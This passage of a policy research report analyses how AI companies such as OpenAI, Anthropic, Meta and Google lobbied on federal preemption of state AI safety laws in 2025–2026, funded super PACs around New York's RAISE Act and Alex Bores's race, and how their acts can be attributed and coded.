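| OpenAI | Preempt rules on frontier model security for companies that join the partnership | Voluntary partnership only |
| Google | Preempt laws that would affect frontier models | Rules in proportion to the risk of each use; transparency without giving up trade secrets |
| Meta | Preempt, because divergent state laws are unworkable | No export controls on open models |
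| Microsoft | – | Risk-based rules for each sector, built on existing law; more money for the government's standards institute |
| Anthropic | – | Mandatory tests if evidence shows critical national security risks; stricter export controls |

In its response, which TechTarget quotes, Google called the state rules a "chaotic patchwork". In the passages that the Harvard study quotes, neither Google nor Meta offered a new safety duty in exchange for preemption. Anthropic's request did name a duty that Congress could have written into law, although the company could have backed out later by arguing that the evidence of risk was too weak.

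Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* found sensible ideas about energy and chip exports in the companies' responses, but also "long wishlists of risks they do not want to be liable for".

### What the Harvard study found

Carvão and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify all 10,068 comments that the White House published in April 2025. They also read 45 of them closely, including 16 from companies they classed as Big Tech, a group that ranged from Google and OpenAI to Uber and Verizon.

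The model assigned most comments two of six "worldviews". An accelerationist, for instance, wants speed and sees regulation as an obstacle, while a safety advocate worries most about catastrophic risks. The model discarded 485 comments as off-topic, vague or unserious. That left 16 comments from Big Tech, 249 from smaller technology companies and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from what the study calls civil society.

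OpenAI, Meta and Amazon were classed as accelerationists, and Microsoft and IBM as "responsible AI" advocates, who stressed trust and documentation but preferred voluntary standards. Apart from Anthropic, the industry said little about safety. Carvão and colleagues describe preemption as a defining disagreement between industry and civil society. Google, Meta and the venture capital firms wanted it, while civil society groups tended to welcome experiments by the states.

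The findings for the large companies are fairly solid because the researchers read all 16 responses themselves. The counts for the full set are weaker evidence. Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on about 85 percent of the worldview classifications in a trial, but two models can make the same mistake. The civil society group also includes JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and every trade association, even those that represent technology companies, so the counts probably understate the split between the industry and its critics. None of the six worldviews corresponds to a position on preemption. The commenters also chose to write in, which weakens the study's claim that the comments are a representative snapshot of American opinion.

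The study also records the best economic argument for preemption, which came from investors. True Ventures warned of a "50-state AI regulatory morass" that startups could not afford to navigate. This is a good reason to avoid fifty different laws on everyday uses of AI. It has much less force against the state laws on frontier models, because California's law covers only models that few startups could afford to train.

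### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill put no federal safety duties in their place. Trump backed it, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium, according to the Future of Life Institute, which matched Amodei's public objections to it.

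The same summary lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as supporters of preemption in 2025, based mainly on the Action Plan responses they filed two months before the House vote. Those responses show that the three companies wanted Congress to override state laws, but not that they asked for this particular moratorium. Stronger evidence of their support comes from August, after the Senate vote, when Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that all three were pressing the White House and Congress to block state regulation.

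### The executive order and the Colorado lawsuit

Trump then tried to act without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and OpenAI had noted in its Action Plan response that preemption would require an act of Congress. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) expected the administration's legal theories to meet significant obstacles.

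The first case nevertheless went the administration's way (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On 9 April 2026, xAI sued Colorado to block its AI Act, a law on discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. Two weeks later, the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court blocked enforcement three days later, and state lawmakers moved to replace the Act with a narrower one. Because Colorado gave way so quickly, the case is a poor guide to what would happen if a state fought back.

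xAI's suit does not contradict Musk's support for SB 1047 in 2024, because that bill dealt with catastrophes and Colorado's law with discrimination. But xAI used a court to remove a binding rule, and a study of letters and lobbying reports alone would miss it.

The White House also asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens". Its legislative framework recommended barring states from regulating AI development, according to Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

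### Federal bills in 2026

By the summer, members of Congress were combining preemption with duties for AI developers. On 4 June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

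Six days later, Anthropic publicly asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026). OpenAI was warmer towards the draft. In July, Lehane called it "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions deserved support, without specifying which. OpenAI could lobby for the duties, the preemption or both without contradicting that statement.

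On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Its requirements would vary with the size of the developer and include independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of rules.

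Senate negotiators went further in September. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. OpenAI would get the preemption it wants, but also a blocking power that its blueprint rejects. Anthropic would get the blocking power, but perhaps with broader preemption than it accepts. If the companies' comments on the draft are published, they should show which part each company cares about more.

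Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. Congress had enacted no federal standard for frontier models by early December 2026. Bills still pending when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI published its blueprint two days before the Obernolte–Trahan draft and six days after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315. In it, OpenAI argues that states have tested ideas for regulating frontier AI, and that California, New York and Illinois have arrived at similar laws. It says Congress should now adopt what those laws have in common, add to it, and then preempt state laws on the same risks. Until then, the matching state laws that Lehane was promoting would serve as a national standard. States could still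 legislate on other subjects, such as child protection and electricity.

The federal law would require developers to assess and reduce severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report incidents, secure their models against theft and hire independent auditors every year. It would later add mandatory CAISI evaluations, which the Institute for Security and Technology criticised and which could not block a release.

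The blueprint reverses OpenAI's 2025 position on binding duties. In 2025 the company offered a voluntary partnership in return for protection from liability. The blueprint proposes enforceable penalties and opposes blanket protection from liability. It also calls states "valuable laboratories", although OpenAI had warned in 2025 that state laws could help China by burdening American companies.

In both years, OpenAI wanted Congress to override state rules on frontier safety, but in 2026 it was willing to accept much more federal regulation in return. It also had less to lose by then, because three states had passed frontier safety laws despite its earlier efforts. If Congress copied the duties in those laws into federal law, OpenAI would still have to meet them, but preemption could protect it from stricter state laws in future. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With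 Reverse Federalism Strategy* took the cynical view that AI companies were doing everything they could to "work the refs".

OpenAI began to turn towards mandatory rules before the Hugging Face incident, when it endorsed mandatory audits in Illinois in May. The incident may have accelerated that turn, as Forkast argues.

The weakest point of the blueprint is its timing. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Congress could preempt state laws quickly, while the methods for measuring severe risks and the certified assessors would take years to develop. In the meantime, developers could be free of state laws without a working federal system. OpenAI wrote that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place", which could mean either that Congress has passed it or that CAISI can run it.

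### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic also accepts preemption, but on stricter terms than other companies: its June 2026 framework requires a federal law that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" proposed there. Even then, Anthropic says Congress should displace state law only on the specific functions the federal law takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risks. It also says that courts should resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states, and that complying with the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

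Anthropic's framework offers several ways to block or deter dangerous models, without settling on one set of strongest measures. In one version an agency could prohibit further releases directly, and in another it would have to ask a court. Anthropic could therefore accept or reject quite different bills without departing from its text. A sceptic might add that Congress was never likely to meet the condition, which would make it a polite way of opposing preemption. This matters little for scoring, because state laws would stay in force if Congress did not meet the condition.

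### A rule for coding preemption requests

The fairest way to code a preemption request is to compare the duties in force if it succeeds with the duties in force if it fails. A researcher could do this in four steps:

1. Take the request as the company wrote it on a given date, including any federal duties it asked for in the same document.
2. List the duties that developers would face two years later if Congress granted the whole request. Voluntary commitments do not count, and neither do duties that no authority could yet enforce.
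3. List the duties that they would face on the same date if Congress did nothing.
4. Record whether success would leave more duties, fewer, or an unclear result.

The two-year interval is somewhat arbitrary, but some interval is necessary. No state had a frontier safety law in force in March 2025, so OpenAI's request would have removed no such law if Congress had granted it then. By March 2027, because the request failed, developers will be subject to laws in California, New York and Illinois. A researcher coding the request in 2025 could not have known which bills would pass, so it is sensible to assign a provisional code based on the laws and serious bills of the time and to publish any later correction beside it.

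| Request or proposal | If it succeeds | If it fails | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Voluntary partnership; no state frontier rules for companies that join | State laws | Fewer duties |
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most state AI laws suspended; no federal replacement | State laws | Fewer duties |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Federal duties based on three state laws, plus CAISI evaluations; no state rules on the same risks | Those three laws and any stricter ones that follow | More duties if the federal system works in time; otherwise unclear |
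| Anthropic, June 2026 | Independent evaluation, risk reports and a power to block or deter releases; narrow preemption | State laws | More duties |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Mostly a federal minimum that states can exceed | State laws | More duties |

A call for "one national framework" that doesn't say what the framework would require should be coded as unclear. Counting it as support for regulation would give the company credit for being vague, and counting it as opposition would assume a motive. If the company adds that the framework should be voluntary, as OpenAI did in 2025, the call should be coded as "fewer duties".

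Congress may also grant only part of a request, such as preemption without federal duties, so a researcher should record what the company wants in that case. Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. OpenAI's blueprint describes what should happen once a federal framework exists, but does not commit the company to opposing preemption without one. If a committee removes the duties from a bill but keeps the preemption, OpenAI's next letter will be the best evidence of what the company wanted.

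## Trade associations, super PACs and other groups that act for companies

Companies also influence legislation through groups that do not carry their names. Trade associations write to legislators on behalf of their members. Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must name their donors, pay for advertisements for and against candidates. Non-profits called 501(c)(4) groups, after a section of the US tax code, campaign on policy and usually do not have to name their donors. It is hard to decide when the actions of any of these groups count as a company's own.

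Trade associations fought New York's RAISE Act in 2025. A network of super PACs with money from OpenAI's president then spent over $8 million against one of the bill's sponsors.

### What the RAISE Act requires

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. In a summary published by the New York State Senate, the sponsors said the bill would require the largest AI companies to write safety and security protocols for severe risks. In Empire Report New York's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation*, investors who opposed the bill complained about annual third-party audits.

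Governor Kathy Hochul signed a revised RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 later became the first state law to require audits, which means the revised New York act had dropped them.

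### The letters against the bill

The opposition began with a joint letter in May 2025. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* lists the signatories, including the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the Business Software Alliance and CCIA, which later asked the EU to delay its AI Act.

CCIA (2025) followed on 3 June with its own letter, asking the Assembly's leaders to hold the bill "without a vote". It objected that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models, and that the bill would void contracts shifting this liability to users. CCIA argued that if a mechanic modifies an engine and the car explodes, the mechanic is liable, not the engine's maker. That is a fair point about modified models, but an engine maker still has to test its engines before selling them, and the safety protocols were closer to that duty.

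A week later the AI Alliance (2025), which promotes open-source AI, told legislators that the bill would effectively ban the release of large open models in New York. Once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot control how people use it. The Alliance also complained that the bill relied on whether a developer could "reasonably foresee and prevent" harmful uses. This seems to conflict with CCIA's claim that developers would be liable for *unforeseeable* uses. Unless legislators changed the text between the two letters, CCIA probably overstated the liability.

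The Alliance had a better argument about the bill's threshold, which depended on the computing power used in training. It said that smaller, more efficient models were already competing with the largest ones, so computing power was a poor measure of risk. That is a reason to choose another threshold, but the Alliance did not suggest one. Neither letter offered replacement wording for any clause. On 17 June, after the bill had passed, CCIA (2025) asked Hochul to veto it.

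Tech:NYC, which represents New York City's technology industry, opposed the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed. In its June statement, Tech:NYC (2025) called the bills of that session well-intentioned but warned that they would "squander our state's position as a leader in AI". In December, Tech:NYC (2025) thanked Hochul for signing the Act and welcomed its alignment with California's law.

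American Innovators Network also ran a public campaign. In *PROTECT NEW YORK’S TECH ECONOMY*, it told readers that the bill would "crush small startups with compliance burdens". The bill's duties fell on the largest developers, so it could hurt startups only indirectly, for instance if they lost access to open models. According to Transformer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is one of the group's backers.

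### Which companies the associations represented

None of the three associations named its members in its letter or statement, though CCIA linked to its list. CCIA's members have included Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in 2023, and Google and Facebook (now Meta) were among the founders of Tech:NYC in 2016. Companies join and leave, so anyone scoring the letters would need the membership lists for June 2025.

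Meta had ties to all three associations, and their arguments served its interests. CCIA and the AI Alliance focused on open models, which Meta was then releasing while OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed. Meta had also asked the White House that spring not to put export controls on open models. This makes it plausible that Meta agreed with the letters, but not that it asked for them. IBM and many smaller developers had the same interest in open models.

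Google and Meta did not sign the letters in their own names, so the letters don't show whether either company pushed for the opposition, went along with it, or argued against it inside the association and lost.

OpenAI first took its own position on the RAISE Act in 2026, when it backed the act as part of Lehane's "reverse federalism". Hochul had already signed the revised version by then, so OpenAI's support does not contradict the associations' objections to the earlier text.

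### How Leading the Future works

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and said it aimed to spend $100 million. Its leaders are Josh Vlasto, who has worked for Democrats including Senator Chuck Schumer, and Zac Moffatt, who runs a Republican consulting firm. They promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*). The group says it supports federal rules.

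The founders copied Fairshake, a super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Vlasto worked for Fairshake too. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method, which is to raise a very large fund, punish candidates who favour unwelcome regulation, and reward friendly ones in both parties.

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's tracker of political money, breaks the network down as follows.

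| Group | Type | Role | Reported federal campaign spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Collects most of the money and passes it on | – |
| Think Big | Super PAC | Democratic races | $18.5 million |
| American Mission | Super PAC | Republican races | $16.3 million |
| Building the Future | Super PAC | Candidates who favour data centres | $2.5 million |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) | Campaigns on policy | Not disclosed |

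The super PACs raised $80.8 million, and four people gave $75 million of it. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each in two instalments. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each in September 2025.

In April 2026, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is much more than the super PACs' filings show. Part of the difference may be money for Build American AI, which does not appear in those filings. Leading the Future may also have counted pledges. It had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million in all, but they never gave the second half.

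Build American AI was set up to promote the industry's agenda in Congress and the states, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported at its launch. Together with Leading the Future, it ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. The newsletter Obsolete, citing WIRED, reported that marketing agencies working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 a video to present Chinese AI as a threat. In June 2026 the group admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X, at least one of which posed as an opponent of AI.

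The super PACs' spending is also hard to trace. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint to the Federal Election Commission in which the watchdog group accused Think Big and American Mission of paying for goods and services through shell companies.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores ran for Congress in 2026 in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Vlasto and Moffatt explained their opposition to him in a statement quoted in Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, accusing him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would hold back American AI.

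The advertisements began while Hochul was deciding what to do with the RAISE Act, and shortly afterwards Transformer reported that she was considering a weaker version. The super PAC may have added to the pressure on her. But trade associations had been asking her to reject the bill since June, so the timing cannot show which of them influenced her, if either did.

Leading the Future probably spent the money to keep Bores from writing similar laws in Congress and to warn other legislators. It spent most of the money after the RAISE Act had become law, too late to stop it. Both aims also fit the group's endorsement of the Act by mid-2026, after it had spent millions against Bores, the Act's co-author.

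Reports of the spending differ mainly because they count different groups. Leading the Future's network spent about $8.2 million against Bores. The super PACs of Public First, a network that wants stronger AI safeguards, spent $13.2 million to support him, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Those two amounts account for the $21.3 million that Sledge gives for the two networks. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) also counts other supporters of Bores, such as the super PAC Dream NYC, and gives a total of roughly $27 million.

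Bores narrowly lost the Democratic primary on 23 June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported that on election night he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future's main target had lost, but the group had not gained an ally in Congress. It is unclear whether its money decided the race, because Bores's supporters outspent it by more than two to one.

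Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future's largest spending in those races supported Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

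### OpenAI's denial and the operative's messages

On 1 June 2026, three weeks before the New York primary, OpenAI tried to separate itself from Leading the Future. It wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded PAC. It said that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future "in a personal capacity", that OpenAI did not direct the group or "have visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for the company.

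A month earlier, Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, had described the relationship differently. He told Transformer in a text message that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". Asked later how the work was divided, he said "the corporate funders all have a say", but that the funders dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, who ran Leading the Future, which funded his group.

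Both organisations rejected this. Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson for Leading the Future, said the group and its affiliates, including the 501(c)(4), had never received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made all the decisions. An OpenAI spokesperson said neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

Leamer may have said "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman. This would fit the filings, which show money from the Brockmans and none from the company. It would also fit the denials, since the Brockmans could give to Leading the Future, which could then pay for Build American AI, without the couple donating to the non-profit itself. But it would not explain his remark that the funders "have a say". On that point his casual message conflicts with a spokesperson's formal denial, and no public document settles which is right.

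OpenAI's post also left out how the super PAC began. Lehane took part in early conversations about the need for such a group and advised on setting it up. OpenAI confirms that he was consulted but says he is not currently involved. Transformer reported that people in AI policy circles believed Lehane had picked Vlasto as co-leader, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it when asked. The lack of a denial is weak evidence that the rumour is true, though the two men had worked together on Fairshake.

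People in Washington often treat OpenAI and Leading the Future as one organisation. Obsolete, whose author is a critic of OpenAI, quotes the policy strategist Dave Kasten as saying that congressional offices routinely begin with "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. The journalist Teddy Schleifer explained that this can suit a company, because it can disown an executive's gift when it is embarrassing and take credit for it when it is useful. Brockman told WIRED that his political donations served OpenAI's mission, which makes it harder to accept at face value that he gave in a "personal capacity".

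At first the super PAC's aims were close to OpenAI's. Both wanted federal law to override state rules, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had supported the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. By May 2026 their positions had begun to differ. Two weeks after OpenAI endorsed SB 315, Build American AI also supported the bill but warned that its audits could become "politicized or ineffective", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. This criticism suggests that OpenAI did not control the non-profit, since OpenAI had just endorsed the audit provision.

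Transformer draws nearly the opposite conclusion from events in the same weeks. It points out that the super PAC network endorsed SB 315 and the RAISE Act soon after OpenAI moved in that direction, while the American Innovators Network opposed both. This suggests that the super PAC's leaders cared about OpenAI's position, or at least Brockman's. But they could have cared without taking orders, because they were still hoping for another $25 million from Brockman.

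That money did not arrive. About ten days after OpenAI's post, Brockman told staff in a Slack message that he felt terrible about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time". In *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, Stan (2026) notes that he never announced the decision publicly. In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) draws on internal messages and attributes the decision to pressure from staff.

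### Anthropic and Public First Action

In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million donation from its own funds to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that campaigns for AI safeguards. It gave another $20 million in July. Public First Action is the parent of three super PACs: Public First; Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans.

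Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using the first gift to influence federal elections, but neither organisation said so for about two months, and newspapers assumed that the money would pay for election advertisements. Transformer revealed the restriction in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, after asking Anthropic whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. The silence helped Public First Action, because politicians who favoured safeguards could believe that a rich company would help defend them. When Anthropic (2026) announced the July donation, it stated that neither gift could be used to influence an election at any level.

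The restriction prevents Anthropic's gifts from paying for political campaigns, but the gifts still increase how much campaign spending the group can legally do. A 501(c)(4) group can generally spend just under half its budget on campaigns. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it may be able to spend nearly another $40 million from other donors on elections.

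Public First Action transferred nearly $10 million to the super PAC Jobs and Democracy between April and June 2026, while the super PAC was supporting Bores, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The original donors are not publicly known. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised this secrecy, which is also a problem with Build American AI.

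In May and June, Anthropic employees gave at least $3.15 million to Public First's super PACs, including $1 million from Amodei. His donation should count as Anthropic's if Brockman's counts as OpenAI's.

### Meta's committees and the OpenAI employees

Meta's political money is the easiest to attribute because the company finances its own committees. Axios reported in *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) that Meta put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project to fight state AI bills it considered onerous. Meta put another $20 million into a committee for California. It also backs Forge the Future, which works on state races in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois.

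By June 2026 these committees had spent only $1.9 million, and the two largest were dormant, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Meta may have wanted legislators to know the money existed, or it may have been saving it. Either way, the $65 million in the two dormant funds is better evidence of what Meta was prepared to do than of what it did.

Some OpenAI employees donated to the other side. Seven of them gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded partly to counter Leading the Future. Research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe gave $200,000 of that and another $200,000 to Dream NYC. Fearn also cites about $220,000 in direct donations from OpenAI employees to Bores and two other candidates, including Scott Wiener, the author of California's AI safety bills. These donations total about $635,000, roughly a fortieth of what the Brockmans gave.

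An employer's name in a donation record is not enough to show that the company supports the recipient. Cerón Uribe's gifts, for example, do not show that OpenAI supports Bores. One reason to treat Brockman's gift differently is that a president has far more authority over company policy than a research engineer.

The available totals end on different dates:

| Network | Money from companies and their staff | Total raised | Federal or state campaign spending |
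|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $25 million from the Brockmans | $80.8 million by its super PACs | $37.3 million, through the election |
| Public First | $40 million from Anthropic, barred from elections; at least $3.15 million from its staff | $80 million claimed by June | $23.3 million by late October |
| Meta's committees | All from Meta, as far as is known | At least $65 million | $1.9 million by June |
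| Guardrails Alliance | Over $215,000 from OpenAI employees | About $742,000 by June | – |

The $80 million figure comes from Public First Action itself, as reported in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and predates Anthropic's second gift. Stan reported that AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats through the November election. That total excludes state races, where Meta was most active, and policy campaigns by the non-profits.

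### Did OpenAI itself donate?

Campaign Legal Center wrote in its September 2026 report that "AI developers like OpenAI and Anthropic", along with Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz, had given over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups. OpenAI had said in June that it had given nothing to super PACs, and its spokesperson had denied that the company gave to Build American AI. These accounts cannot both be right unless OpenAI started giving to such groups over the summer, and it had promised to be transparent if it did.

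The public filings support OpenAI, showing $25 million from the Brockmans and no gift from the company. Campaign Legal Center had been more careful in May, when it described the donors as including "the leaders of OpenAI". The later wording probably attributed a gift by the company's president to the company itself. This is an easy mistake, because federal records list each donor's employer and trackers add up donations by employer. Citation Needed, for example, credits an AI company with giving $25 million to Leading the Future, the same amount the Brockmans gave.

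It is also doubtful that Altman gave to a super PAC. Gizmodo found that, apart from $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, which is not a super PAC, his largest political contributions in 2025 were $7,000 and $6,600, both to Democratic committees.

The wording is accurate for Anthropic, which gave to a 501(c)(4) group. But Citation Needed makes a similar mistake when it describes Anthropic as the main funder of the Public First super PAC. Anthropic's corporate gifts could not be used to fund the super PAC, and the named donors include Anthropic employees.

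Build American AI is a non-profit that does not have to disclose its donors, so no filing can prove that OpenAI never gave to it. The available evidence is the denials from OpenAI and Leading the Future on one side and Leamer's message on the other. A researcher should record "no known company donation" and correct the entry if new evidence appears.

### Evidence for attribution

Money from the company should count most. If a company pays a group to fight state AI bills, that campaign is part of the company's lobbying position. If the company restricts how its money can be used, only the permitted uses should count directly. Membership dues are weaker evidence. An executive's personal gift belongs in a separate column under the executive's name. It deserves more weight if the executive runs the company and the group campaigns on regulation of the company, and both are true of Brockman.

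**Control** means the power to choose the group's targets or stop a campaign. Contracts, board seats and messages approving an advertisement would be good evidence of control. Agreement on policy is not good evidence, because people with similar interests often want the same law. Disagreement, such as Build American AI's doubts about audits, is more informative because it suggests that a company lacks control, though the company might also tolerate a small difference that makes the group look independent.

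**Shared staff** can show that a company had a channel to the group, and a person who works for both at once is strong evidence of one. Lehane's advice at the start ties OpenAI to the creation of Leading the Future, but not to each decision its leaders made a year later.

**Public dissent** should reduce how much of a group's act is attributed to a company if the company names the act it disagrees with and speaks in time to affect it. OpenAI's June post came before the New York primary, but it did not mention Bores or ask Leading the Future to stop attacking him. Lehane's later remark that OpenAI was not "so much into the tactics" was hardly more specific. A member of a trade association could dissent by writing to the legislature that it does not share the association's view of a bill. Dissent should not offset a company's own funding of a campaign, because the company can stop paying.

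Applied to the main cases, these tests give the following results.

| Act | Company | Main evidence for attribution | Main evidence against | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters against RAISE | Meta | Ties to the associations; arguments that suited it | Many other members; no known part in the letters | Weak |
| Campaign against Bores | OpenAI | Its president's gift; Lehane's early advice | No known company money; denial of control | Partial |
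| Policy campaigns by Public First Action | Anthropic | $40 million given for this purpose | Other donors also pay | Strong |
| Advertisements for Bores | Anthropic | Gifts from its chief executive and staff to the network | Ban on using company money for elections | Partial |
| American Technology Excellence Project | Meta | $45 million from the company | None known | Strong |

"Partial" means that the advertising campaign about Bores belongs in OpenAI's record, with the money attributed to Brockman, but separately from what the company itself asked legislators to do. Proof that OpenAI had paid Build American AI, or that Lehane had helped choose Bores as a target, would justify counting the campaign as part of the company's lobbying position.

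## Studies and scorecards that already compare companies

Two academic studies and three scorecards cover how AI companies try to influence regulation. They are useful for finding evidence, but none reliably measures the gap between what a company says in public and what it asks legislators to do. The academic studies do not score individual companies, and the scorecards give conflicting accounts of publicly documented events.

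### What experts thought in early 2024

*How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines what would count as regulatory capture in US policy on general-purpose AI and how companies try to achieve it. It defines capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024: two with current or former congressional staff, and the rest with academics, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

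The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. In 15 interviews they picked agenda-setting (steering what policymakers discuss), and in 13 they picked advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. These numbers measure how many experts thought a method important, not how often companies used it.

Only four experts named donations, but the interviews took place more than a year before the super PAC Leading the Future existed. One expert cited Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 announcement that it would oppose candidates hostile to advanced technology. The firm later became one of the super PAC's main funders.

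Most of the experts feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one thought the idea made no sense for "billion-dollar training runs". This counts somewhat against the charge that AI companies want rules to keep rivals out, although the experts were speaking two years before Anthropic proposed its framework. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to copy what it already does, so that only its competitors have to spend more. Anthropic's support for SB 53 would fit that motive, but it could also be sincere.

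Most interviewees did not think that the industry had already captured US AI policy. Wei and colleagues do claim that many companies which support regulation in public are "often much less supportive in private", but they base this on two earlier articles, including Perrigo's in TIME, and not on their own interviews. Citing both TIME and Wei and colleagues for the gap between public and private positions therefore partly counts the same evidence twice.

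In the study's interviews, a congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and two European experts thought that larger companies may have more control over an association's decisions. That is a reason to attribute an association's letter more to Google or Meta than to a small member. The study looked only for harmful influence, so it would miss cases where a company persuaded legislators to fix a bad clause.

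### What 100 news articles can show

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) studies how companies gain influence over AI regulation and the arguments they use to justify it. The researchers work at institutions including Trinity College Dublin, Edinburgh, Delft and Carnegie Mellon. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and developed a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring events and exaggerating what AI can do. The team then labelled 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms.

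The team drew 25 of the 100 articles at random from a set that the experts had compiled because the articles concerned capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of four events: the UK AI summit, the final negotiations on the EU AI Act, and the summits in Seoul and Paris. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 articles as coverage of those events, but the team chose only the Reuters reports on that basis.

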